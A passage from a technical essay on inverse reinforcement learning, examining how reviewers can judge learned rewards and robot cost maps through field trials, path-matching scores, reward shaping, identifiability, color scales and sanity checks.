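Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a larger site by having a team member who had not worked on the overhead costs produce a separate set of paths. On their measure of error, routes planned on the learned map differed from those paths 23 percent less than routes planned on the other map did. This was a good use of an independent expert, who could judge the ground without having to judge either map.

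They then sent Crusher over two courses, changing only the overhead map between runs:

| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, hand-made | 6.49 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, hand-made | 5.81 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no overhead map | 6.19 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

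With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly farther but incurred 23 percent less cost on the first course and 15 percent less on the second. On the second course, the hand-made map led it over a worse spot than it met with no overhead map. The costs in the table come from data collected by Crusher's onboard cameras and laser scanners, scored with a formula that engineers had also written by hand. Silver and colleagues defend the formula as a measure of safety because it had performed well in many earlier trials. Even so, agreement with this formula is less direct evidence of safety than a count of accidents.

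The team later learned the onboard costs from demonstrations as well. Over more than three years, engineers had changed the structure of the hand-made formula 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times. The demonstrations took a few hours and covered about 3 kilometers. In 295 trials with each version, the best learned costs led to about 9 emergency stops, compared with about 8 for the hand-made formula.

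Another learned version led to about 16 stops. The team had fitted it to Crusher's long-range planner, which ignores the limits on how a vehicle can turn. A planner that respects those limits needs a higher cost on an obstacle before it will swerve, so the costs were too low for the planner that steered Crusher. Someone looking at the map could have seen high costs on obstacles and low costs on open ground and found nothing wrong, because a picture of the map does not show whether the costs are high enough for a particular planner.

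### Four maps that disagreed about pits

Zhu and colleagues trained four cost maps on different kinds of driving. Three of the maps were trained on scenes with pits in the road. In one set of these scenes, the team's own drivers avoided the pits. For the other two sets, the researchers drew artificial paths on real terrain, imagining a stronger vehicle whose driver would cross pits to save time.

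| Paths used for training | Origin of the paths | How the map treated pits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving on straight, flat roads | Real | Planned routes ran through them |
| Avoiding pits | Real | More expensive than flat road |
| Crossing pits only when they block the way | Artificial | Cheaper than flat road |
| Crossing every pit on the road | Artificial | Cheapest of all |

All four maps gave trees and bushes a high cost, so a reviewer who checked only those would have approved every map. The last map did not give pits a high cost, and a reviewer who expected it to would have rejected it, although it was faithful to its demonstrations. Its routes came closest to the paths it was meant to copy, with an average distance of 2.26 on the study's measure, against 4.20 for the map that avoided pits. However, artificial paths that follow a fixed rule may be easier to copy. Whether the rejection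 would be right depends on the question the review is meant to answer, as it did for the nasty driver's weights.

The third map was open to a better objection, which a reviewer who knew the demonstrators' rule could have made. A driver who crosses pits only when they block the way does not prefer them to flat road, so the map should have given a pit at least as high a cost as the road around it, but it gave pits a lower cost. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this, and they state that they aimed to show that the method could learn different behaviors, not to find the best map.

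The network that produced the first map was trained on scenes of straight, flat roads, so it did not learn to assign pits a high cost. A reviewer would have noticed this fault only in a scene that contained a pit.

### How studies from 2026 score maps

Recent studies mostly score the routes that a planner finds on a map. In February 2026, Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026), in *OVERSEEC*, presented a system that makes a cost map from a satellite image and a written instruction, with no driving data. They considered an ideal cost hard to define but a ranking of terrains easy to state. For one instruction they ranked roads and trails first, grass second, a baseball field third, trees fourth and buildings fifth. A route's score is the sum of

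rank − 1

over every pixel it crosses, so roads add nothing, grass adds 1 per pixel and buildings add 4. Lower scores are better.

Experts can give a ranking more easily than a set of weights, but this score turns the ranking back into weights by assuming equal steps between ranks. At the study's resolution of 10 centimeters per pixel, driving 10 meters through a building would add 400 points and a 50-meter detour over grass would add 500, so the route through the building would score better. The score is still useful for comparing maps whose routes avoid such errors, and Rana and colleagues also compared their routes with paths that three people had sketched for each instruction. A patch of ground has no single correct cost, because the cost depends on the instruction. The system planned around a river when the text said to avoid it and planned a different route when the text said the river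 was dry, and both routes were close to what people drew.

In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (July 2026), Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues argue that, for driving in general, there is no standard label for how easily ground can be crossed, because that depends on the robot, the terrain and the operator's preferences. Their method, which is not strictly inverse reinforcement learning, learns from 1,130 kilometers of GPS tracks. It treats ground that someone drove on as passable and all other ground as unknown.

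They tested five maps against 356 human trajectories from 20 sites that they had kept out of training. For each trajectory, a planner produced four routes on the map, and they kept the one closest to the human's by Fréchet distance. This is the longest gap between two travelers who follow the two paths from start to finish, each adjusting their speed to keep that gap as small as possible. They also divided the planned route's average cost per cell by the human path's, and did the same for length. A perfect match gives 1 for both ratios.

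| Map | Distance from human path (m) | Cost ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their learned map | 61.3 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Hand-designed, tuned for each site | 68.4 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| OVERSEEC | 77.5 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Trailblazer, an earlier learned map | 91.6 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Height of the ground only | 108.4 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Viswanath and colleagues warn against ranking maps by the ratios. If every cell on a map costs 3, every path has an average cost of 3 and the cost ratio is exactly 1, yet the map contains no information. The height map has respectable ratios but the worst distance. OVERSEEC has the best length ratio, but its cost ratio is 0.23 because the planner took shortcuts over ground that people had avoided. They had instructed OVERSEEC to prefer roads and trails, then grassland, and to treat quarries, water and dense vegetation as lethal. Few drivers would object to that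 order, but the resulting map still did not lead the planner to human routes.

The distance measure also has limits. The learned map did better on 62.5 percent of trajectories, but its average gap of 61 meters is large for paths that averaged 412 meters. As Viswanath and colleagues acknowledge, people drive partly from habit, so a low distance shows that the map agrees with drivers but not that the route was best. In field trials on four routes, operators intervened twice when the robot used the learned map and 14 times when it relied only on its short-range planner. This shows that having a long-range map helps, but the trials did not compare the learned map with another long-range map.

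In October, *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned map with a hand-designed cost formula whose coefficients the team had tuned by inverse reinforcement learning. The team scored each by the average gap between planned and expert paths. The learned map had a smaller gap than the formula at their main site (1.394 against 1.455) and nearly the same gap at a second site (1.399 against 1.397).

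They then drove a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a snowy 1.4-kilometer course. The vehicle needed two interventions with the learned map, both for collisions, and one with the hand-designed formula. A more cautious version of the learned map, which raised the cost of cells where the network's predictions were uncertain, also needed one intervention but had no collisions. A smaller network, which was not trained to fill in ground hidden from the sensors, needed four. With so few events, another day's driving could easily change the order, but the path scores clearly did not establish which map was safest.

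### What looking at the map adds

In the TravSUITE trials, Triest and colleagues found out what had gone wrong by looking at the cost maps. The smaller network had given a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the vehicle headed for it and got stuck in a dead end. Elsewhere, the learned map gave a group of traffic cones too low a cost because the training data had contained none. These faults need different remedies, but a table would list both only as interventions, and a path score would not explain them either.

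Inspecting a cost map can also reveal errors on ground that no test route crosses. Viswanath and colleagues saw that their map correctly assigned high costs to embankments and water, although both resembled grass in the satellite image. They also saw that its costs were too high where grass meets brush, which helped explain why the robot traveled 220 meters on a route that a human drove in 195.

However, the engineers who found these faults had built the maps, and for the cones and the dead end, they already knew where the vehicle had failed. It is much easier to see that a map assigns too low a cost to a cone after the vehicle has tried to drive through it. None of these studies tested whether someone could have found the faults beforehand, or how many sound areas the same person would have wrongly flagged.

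A map can also look familiar because it reflects the engineers' own assumptions. Viswanath and colleagues trained one version of their map on driven paths alone, and it came out nearly uniform away from the paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, heavily used routes scored only 0.019 easier to cross than rarely used alternatives. The gap grew to 0.200 when the team added roads and trails from a public map, past tracks, and rules that favored gentle slopes, small changes in height and surfaces that reflect laser light strongly. An engineer who approves the second map because it shows slopes as hard to cross and trails as easy is partly approving rules that the team wrote.

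Two maps can also look different when the available tests give no way to tell which is better. Triest and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated training on the same drives could produce meaningfully different cost maps. They trained 16 networks and combined the results at three levels of caution. At the most cautious setting, the vehicle steered around moderately tall grass, and at the least cautious it drove through taller patches. On a 1.6-kilometer course, the three settings needed four, three and four interventions, compared with seven for a simple map of obstacles. A reviewer with a firm view on driving through tall grass would have rejected at least one setting, but the intervention counts gave almost no reason to prefer any of them. Comparing the published pictures would not have helped much either, because each setting has its own color scale.

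### Corrections to roads in Google Maps

The Google Maps project mentioned earlier shows how engineers can inspect part of a reward that is too large to read in full. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), training started from a hand-tuned cost that combined travel time with penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward included a separate correction for every road segment in the world. A penalty on nonzero values kept each correction at or near zero unless the recorded trips supported changing it, so the large ones stood out.

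The researchers looked at places with some of the largest corrections and found physical causes:

- In Nottingham, England, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road, and the model learned a large positive correction that canceled the mistaken cost.
- In Spokane, Washington, the data marked a stretch as drivable although flexible posts stood in the way. The model learned a large negative correction, which sent drivers through the proper drive-through lane.
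- In Syracuse, New York, the correction concerned a segment that is closed only occasionally, so it suits some days and not others.

These explanations are stronger than most of those in the clinical studies because anyone can check them in person, for example by looking at the gate in Nottingham. A reviewer who saw only the numbers would probably have relied on the map data, which wrongly marked the Nottingham road as private, and flagged the correction as an error for making that road attractive.

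*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that, for driving worldwide, the share of routes that exactly matched what people drove rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, but this improvement leaves plenty of room for faults. The paper acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travelers want. The three published examples cannot show how common such rewards are, because the researchers chose the locations by the size of the correction and describe only cases where they found a cause. Estimating the error rate would require inspecting a random sample of corrections, including small ones, and reporting those that nobody could explain.

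## Preparing weights and maps so that reviewers can read them

Two rewards can look completely different and still lead to the same behavior. If a reviewer approves one and rejects the other, the judgment depends on a difference that doesn't affect behavior, so no record of the demonstrator's behavior could show whether it is right. Researchers can remove some of these differences before a review and label the rest.

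### Changes that leave behavior alone

Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, so a weight of −0.08 on collisions means little until a reviewer sees the other weights. Some methods appear to fix the scale through α, introduced earlier as a measure of how consistently a demonstrator chooses the better action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that such a demonstrator's choices determine the scale if α is known. But if researchers have to assume a value for α, doubling that value halves the fitted reward.

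Adding the same constant to every step's reward is harmless if the task never ends or always has the same length, because every policy gains the same total. It matters when the demonstrator can affect the length. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks for reward learning, includes one where the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the task early. Adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes it +1, which changes the best policy from stopping at once to continuing until time runs out.

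*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a remedy: add a state after the end of the task and fix its reward at zero, so that no constant can be added to every reward. This assumes that time after the end is worth nothing. An intensive-care record can end in discharge or death, and both would have the same value under this assumption unless the reward for the last step differs.

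Adding a constant to every cost on a map can also change the planned route, because paths differ in length. In the earlier example, short grass cost 1 and brush cost 5, so a detour over grass was often worthwhile. Multiplying both costs by 10 doesn't change the route. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 15, so even two patches of grass cost more than one of brush, and the planner routes through the brush.

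The third change, reward shaping, is the hardest to see. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and replaces the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a walker goes down a corridor from A to B to C to the goal, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting (γ = 1). The potential Φ is −5 at B and zero everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
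|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| B to C | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| C to goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The original reward describes someone who wants to arrive soon. The shaped version makes B no more dangerous than before, because the walker regains on leaving B whatever they lost on entering it. But B now looks dangerous and C looks desirable, especially to a reviewer who reads rewards one state at a time, as people tend to do.

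Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this form preserves the best policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive scaling may alter it. In tasks that end, the final states need a potential of zero, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. Suppose B also has a side exit that ends the walk at a reward of −3. Continuing through C is better, at −2. A potential of +2 on the side exit alone would raise its reward to −1 and make it the better choice.

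### How much freedom is left

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how many reward values remain undetermined even with unlimited records. With 200 states and 25 possible treatments, a reward that may depend on both has 5,000 values. The treatment probabilities in each state add to 1, so the doctors' choices supply only 24 independent numbers per state, or 4,800 in total. That leaves 200 free values, one for each state, which correspond exactly to the potentials. If the doctors always chose the best treatment, we could learn even less from the records. A reward that is the same everywhere would then fit any behavior, since it makes every action equally good.

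Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state at a known value, such as zero, a convention described in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026). The rest of the reward then follows from the choices. A clinical team could fix "no treatment" at zero, but it would need to say so on the display, because fixing a different treatment at zero could produce different numbers from the same records.

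Many of the rewards that reviewers see depend only on the state, as do all cost maps of the kind described earlier. This restriction removes much of the freedom, but not all of it:

| Change | Does it preserve the best policy? | Is it still possible if the reward depends only on states? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Yes | Yes |
| Add a constant to every step | Yes, unless behavior affects the length of the task | Yes |
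| Shaping | Yes, if final states have zero potential | Only with some potentials |

A potential is still possible if it changes the reward in each state by the same amount whichever action the demonstrator takes. In the corridor, the walker can only go forward, so any potential is possible, and the shaped reward could be −6 for A, +4 for B and −1 for C. If the walker can also turn back at C, the same potential adds −5 to turning back and nothing to going on. A single reward for C can't include both changes, so having a choice of actions there rules out this potential. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in most environments, shaping is "restricted, but not eliminated."

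Cao and colleagues give the exact condition and an example of the ambiguity that remains. If the states fall into two groups that always alternate, adding c to every state in the first group and subtracting c/γ from every state in the second does not affect behavior. A hospital record with one entry per shift would have this structure if the state includes the shift. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every day shift and subtracting about 10.1 from every night shift would leave the best treatments unchanged, but the doctors would appear to care strongly about the time of day.

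The same problem affects anything the demonstrator cannot influence. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the state includes a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, a weight on a patient's age adds the same total whichever treatment the doctor chooses, unless treatment affects how long the record lasts. A reviewer could read a large negative weight on age as prejudice against older patients, although any other weight would have fitted the records equally well. Researchers should remove such weights from the list or mark them as undetermined.

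Differences between equivalent rewards can still matter in other environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for rewards that depend on states and actions, knowing the reward up to shaping is not enough to reuse it in a new environment. The shaping term in these rewards includes an average over what usually happens next, and that average is wrong once the environment changes. A reviewer who prefers one of two equivalent rewards may therefore know something useful about how the demonstrators would act in another hospital or on other terrain. But the reviewer's knowledge does not come from the records, so their approval does not confirm what was inferred from those records. Demonstrations of the same goals under different conditions would be better evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments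 or discounts can determine the reward up to a constant.

### When two features move together

Correlated features cause a similar problem in ordinary lists of weights. Take two features, each standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. One fit gives them the weights (1, 1) and another gives (2.5, −0.5). The two scores have

- variances of 1 + 1 + 2(0.95) = 3.9 and 6.25 + 0.25 − 2.5(0.95) = 4.125
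- a covariance of 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.95(2.5 − 0.5) = 3.9
- a correlation of 3.9 ÷ √(3.9 × 4.125), or about 0.97

The two lists rank most situations almost identically, but the second feature is good in the first list and bad in the second. A reviewer who expects that feature to be good would approve the first list and reject the second. Chang and colleagues suspected that correlated features had caused the backward signs in their linear hypotension reward.

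The two lists give clearly different scores only when the features' standardized values differ a lot. If the first feature is at its average and the second is one standard deviation above its own, the scores are 1 and −0.5. With normally distributed features, a gap that large between them occurs in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 records.

Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one shrinks as data accumulate, especially if some action changes one feature without the other. For example, if a drug raised only the second feature, doctors who followed the first list would value it and doctors who followed the second would avoid it, so their choices would quickly distinguish the two lists. No amount of data will help if one feature is an exact multiple of the other, a case that Rolland and colleagues exclude by assumption in their theorem on weighted features. They also warn that small errors in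 estimating how the environment behaves can lead to a wrong result when checking whether the reward is identifiable.

With either list, the score rises by 2 when both features rise by one standard deviation (1 + 1, or 2.5 − 0.5). A research team can show reviewers this combined weight and state that the records do not determine how it divides between the two features.

### Units and exchange rates

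The size of a weight depends on its unit. A weight per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the same weight per degree Fahrenheit, so a reviewer who compares raw weights is partly comparing units. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable, but it also makes them depend on the patients or terrain in the records. If temperature barely varied, one standard deviation might be a third of a degree. Reviewers often find it easier to judge a weight for a familiar step, such as 10 millimeters of mercury for blood pressure. Subtracting the mean from a feature adds a constant to the reward, which matters in the tasks of varying length described above.

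A further step is to show the ratios between weights as exchange rates. Suppose a reward gives 0.02 per millimeter of mercury of blood pressure and 0.004 per milliliter of urine an hour. Few intensivists have an opinion about either number, but many would have one about whether a rise of 10 millimeters of mercury is worth as much as an extra 50 milliliters of urine an hour. Working out such a rate also exposed the implausible trade in the "nice" driver's weights.

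Rescaling the weights does not change an exchange rate, and neither does adding a constant to the reward if both situations last equally long. Correlation between features, however, can make the rate unstable. Weights of (1, 1) imply that a fall in one feature offsets an equal rise in the other, whereas weights of (2.5, −0.5) imply that a rise in the first is offset by a rise five times as large in the second. Rates are therefore worth showing only for features, or groups of features, whose weights are stable. If the reward is made of curves, the rate also varies between patients, so it should be shown with its starting point.

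On a map, the equivalent is the distance the planner would drive over one kind of ground to avoid a meter of another. A constant added to every cost shows up in this distance. If grass costs 1 and brush costs 5, the planner would drive up to 5 meters over grass to avoid a meter of brush. Adding 10 to both costs reduces that to about 1.4 meters.

### Simpler versions of the same reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, put the freedom of shaping to use. They search for the potential that makes a reward simplest and show people the result instead of the original. They measure simplicity in two ways:

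- A *sparse* reward has few values far from zero. The cost to minimize is the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|).
- A *smooth* reward changes little from one step to the next. The cost is the average size of the change, or a logarithmic version of it.

The search needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on a table. Jenner and Gleave first tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner. They disguised this reward with three potentials, two based on the distance to the goal and one random. In each case the search recovered something close to the original. It also recovered the outline of a second reward, which favored a diagonal path.

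Learned rewards were harder to make readable. On the grid, rewards learned from comparisons between runs still looked very noisy after the search, though the goal was often easier to see. Rewards from an inverse reinforcement learning method differed even more from the truth, and no potential could remove the difference. Results were better on a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, where the simplified rewards were clearly easier to follow over time. Jenner and Gleave think the noise that remained there was probably an accurate picture of errors in the learned reward. If so, the search is useful even when the result stays noisy, because it removes differences of form and leaves real faults visible. But they judged readability from their own plots and did not test whether other people found more faults with the simplified versions.

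A simplified reward still depends on how the researchers choose to simplify it. In the corridor, the search could reduce every step to zero, with potentials of −3, −2 and −1 for A, B and C. This is a fair result, because a walker who can only go forward reveals no preference. If the researchers keep the total at −3, the smooth measure gives −1 for each step, but the logarithmic sparse measure puts the whole −3 on a single step, and any step scores equally well. A reviewer could then see a hazard at B again. Jenner and Gleave recommend producing several simplified versions and letting the user choose between them, which also helps expose such effects.

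Another approach is to pick one standard representative, called a canonical form, for each set of equivalent rewards. *STARC* (2023) uses canonical forms that remove shaping, then divides the result by its size to remove the scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the "smallest" reward in each set. These methods measure the distance between rewards, and their canonical forms may not be easy to read. Their advantage is that two fits with equivalent rewards become identical.

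A 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still presents simplification as a way to evaluate learned rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead leaves the reward unchanged and explains it with automatically generated alternative courses of action. This approach may suit short lists of weights better, because simplifying with a potential usually turns a weighted sum of one state's features into a function that also depends on the next state.

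### Refits and places without data

A single fit doesn't show which values are stable. Repeated training suggested that the intensivist who reviewed the hypotension reward had probably objected to noise. Reviewers should see the variation between fits from the start, for example as a range beside each weight or a second map showing how much each cell's cost varied. The researchers should first convert all the fits to a common scale and form, because otherwise the variation shown will include differences that don't affect behavior.

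McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show why the variation matters most where data are thin. They simulated two rooms, with a true reward for staying in the inner one, and learned rewards from comparisons between runs. The agent that produced the runs mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data included little about the outer one. Single neural networks sometimes assigned the outer room spuriously high rewards. When the researchers trained new agents on rewards from single networks, some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse. When they used the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

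Averaging is a sensible way to train an agent, but showing only the average can hide disagreement that would make a reviewer suspicious. The display should also include the five separate values or their range. Agreement among refits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the refits all use the same data and model. Repeating the diabetes study's fit many times would not have revealed a fault in its formula.

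On a cost map, gray shading or hatching can mark the cells that neither the drivers nor the planner visited during training. Cells whose cost comes from a rule, such as a default for unknown areas, need a different mark. For a weight or curve, a small histogram of the recorded values would show how much data supports it, such as whether a high reward for a systolic pressure of 200 is based on thousands of measurements or on five.

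### Color scales

Plotting programs often stretch the colors from the lowest value on a map to the highest. A map with costs of 1 and 5 then looks the same as one with costs of 11 and 15, although the planner behaves differently on them. Stretching can also hide differences within one map. If a single cell has a cost of 250, grass at 1 and brush at 5 both fall in the bottom 2 percent of the scale and look almost the same.

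The researchers can solve this by using one scale for all the maps in a review and printing it beside each map. If a few very high costs take up most of the range, they can give everything above a stated limit its own color. A logarithmic scale also separates grass from brush, but equal steps in color then stand for equal ratios of cost, which reviewers may not expect. Printing the costs of a few familiar kinds of ground beside the map helps with either scale.

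Rewards can be positive or negative, so a reward map should clearly show which values are zero. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses red with a minus sign for negative rewards, blue with a plus sign for positive ones and white for zero, with stronger color for values farther from zero. The signs also help readers who cannot easily tell the colors apart. This color scheme works only if zero is a meaningful reference point. It may not be in a task that never ends, because adding a constant to every reward can turn a blue map red without changing the best policy.

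### The risk of false security

Clear displays can make people too confident. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to predict the rewards in simple games, then examined them with maps highlighting the parts of an image where changes most affect the output. In one game, an agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The highlighted areas suggested that the network's prediction depended only on whether a goal was still visible, rather than on whether the agent had covered it.

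The researchers confirmed this with images they made by hand. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, and when they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 for reaching the first. In the original game, its outputs had closely matched the true reward.

But an agent trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every output by a large number doesn't change behavior, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially, even though the swap may look tiny on a plot. The size of a visible difference is therefore a poor guide to its importance. However, they imagined a game in which the fault would be disastrous, because the network would reward the agent for seeking out an object that removes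 all the goals.

They warn that their methods could create "a false sense of security," because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. Every preparation step described here carries the same risk. Standard units, a simplified form and a good color scale make a sound reward easier to recognize, but they also make a faulty one look more professional. Researchers can guard against mistakes in the preparation itself by computing the best policy under both the raw and the prepared reward and checking that the two match. A match shows only that the preparation preserved the reward's behavior, including any faults. Researchers should also keep the raw version available to the reviewer.

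## Checking whether the features guarantee a plausible result

Inferred weights can look sensible because the demonstrations led the algorithm to them, or because the researchers' assumptions had already ruled out most strange-looking results. A reviewer who sees only the final weights cannot tell which happened. The researchers can find out by listing what they assumed before fitting, then refitting the reward without some of those assumptions or without the real demonstrations.

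### Where expectations enter before the data

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a separate reward for each driver from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. Their study and some of the earlier ones show five ways in which researchers' expectations can shape a reward in advance:

- The choice of features limits what a demonstrator can appear to care about. Huang and colleagues used eight features, covering speed, comfort, risk and inconvenience to other drivers. The list has no feature for annoyance at being overtaken, so no driver could turn out to have that motive.
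- Coding and cut-offs set the shape of each feature's effect. Huang and colleagues coded the risk from the car in front as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the gap in seconds. This risk falls from 0.37 to 0.14 between one second and two, but by only about 0.01 between four and five. The learned weight can stretch this curve but not reshape it, so any driver with a negative weight seems to care mostly about short gaps, as a sensible driver would. In the hypotension study, clinicians helped to choose the features but the algorithm learned the cut-offs, so one of them could still surprise the intensivist.
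- Researchers sometimes fix a sign or a whole weight. Huang and colleagues set the collision weight to −10 because this gave a more accurate model than learning it. A reviewer who is pleased to see a strong aversion to collisions is approving a number that the researchers typed in.
- Penalties for roughness or for nonzero values remove oddities. A smoothness penalty can turn noise into a gentle curve that looks like physiology. A sparsity penalty leaves a reviewer with fewer values to question, such as the 73 out of 243 in the hypotension study.
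- Initial values survive wherever the records cannot determine a weight, because changing that weight doesn't improve the fit. Stopping the training early keeps other weights close to their starting points too. Huang and colleagues started from small random weights, which builds in no expectation about signs.

Methods that do without hand-designed features still involve such choices. *Watch This* (2016) presents a neural network that learns cost maps for city driving from raw sensor measurements, but its designers had already chosen to summarize those measurements mainly by height. For each cell of the map, the network received the average height, the variation in height and whether the sensor could see the cell.

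A newer method, *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program and improves it over many rounds by comparing it with expert demonstrations. People can read and check the program, and the policies trained on it performed well. However, a language model has learned from human writing what most tasks are for, so its program might look sensible even if the demonstrations contributed little.

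### A network that started from a hand-made map

The clearest case of a built-in expectation is Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*. They first trained a network to reproduce a cost map that engineers had made by hand, then trained it on 25,000 samples of driving by 13 people in Milton Keynes, England. The engineers' map marked a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it covered too large a range of heights, and widened each obstacle to allow for the size of the vehicle.

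The researchers pretrained the network on a hand-made map because such a map supplies a target for every cell, including those far from any driven path. A network trained only on the driving produced maps with noisy areas and obstacles that did not exist. The pretrained network's maps had fewer such faults and more distinct obstacle boundaries. If an engineer trusts the pretrained network's maps because they look clean, that trust rests partly on the hand-made map.

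Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how well each map predicted human driving. Lower is better on both measures:

| Map | Negative log likelihood of human paths | Distance from human paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.402 | 0.286 |
| Learned from driving only | 47.535 | 0.218 |
| Pretrained on the hand-made map, then learned from driving | 46.767 | 0.182 |

Driving data alone improved the likelihood score by 8.9 and distance by 0.068. Pretraining improved them by another 0.8 and 0.036. The driving data therefore accounted for most of the improvement in prediction, although much of the improvement in appearance came from the engineers' map.

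The drivers' influence is clearest where the hand-made map was wrong. That map marked slopes as obstacles because they rise too much within a cell, and it marked stairs as passable because each step is low enough. After training on the driving data, the pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as impassable, corrections it could not have copied from the hand-made map.

Reviewers should therefore focus on the differences between the learned map and its starting point. Wulfmeier and colleagues were considering a network that would learn only this difference. A picture of the difference would suit a review well, because it would leave out everything the engineers had put in.

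However, some differences do not reflect the drivers' preferences. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles starting about 13 meters ahead of the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstration paths. The planner visited cells beyond that distance but the demonstrations never did, so training gave those cells high costs.

### How much an approval is worth

Suppose a sound reward looks sensible 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the features and constraints are so restrictive that a wrong reward looks sensible 80 percent of the time. If the reward had a 50 percent chance of being sound before the review, its chance after an approval is

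(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

With looser features, a wrong reward might look sensible only 20 percent of the time, and the same approval would raise the chance that the reward is right to 83 percent. The reviewer may be equally careful in both cases. Approval means little with the tighter features because they leave few oddities to find, whereas in the earlier example from the clinical studies, the reviewer could explain most oddities away.

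The probability of a plausible result is easiest to calculate for the signs of the weights. A reviewer might expect a particular sign for each of a reward's five features. If each sign were a coin flip, unaffected by the data, all five would match 1 time in 32 (2⁵). They would match every time if the researchers had constrained the signs to the expected ones, whether or not the reward was sound.

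| Signs left free | Chance that a coin-flip reward matches all five | Chance that the reward is sound after a full match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 79% |
| 0 | Certain | 50% |

The first two rows assume that a sound reward matches 95 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues kept all seven ventilation weights between 0 and 1, so their study belongs in the bottom row.

Treating the signs in a wrong reward as coin flips probably underestimates how often it will look right. A badly fitted reward can still get most signs right from crude patterns, such as doctors giving more drugs to sicker patients, and the signs of correlated features are not independent. The chance that a wrong reward looks right is therefore hard to calculate, but researchers can estimate it by deliberately producing wrong rewards and checking how many look right.

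### Lessons from explanations of neural networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already tried this on saliency maps, highlighted images like those that Michaud and colleagues used to examine learned rewards. In one test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network, which could only memorize those labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

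Some kinds of map hardly changed when the weights were random, and others still showed the outline of the object. After training on shuffled labels, several kinds still highlighted the handwritten digit, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake some of these maps for genuine ones. The outlines came from the image itself, since a simple edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar pictures.

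Cost maps probably have the same weakness. A network with random weights will usually give grass and gravel different costs because the inputs differ, so the border between them will show. Visible terrain borders, which Guaman Castro and colleagues checked for, might therefore appear even with an untrained network. Checking which side of the border costs more gives better evidence, because in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, random weights often left a map's outlines in place but scrambled its positive and negative values.

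*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for many newer methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomized network, but calls passing this test a low bar.

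### Refitting the reward as a control

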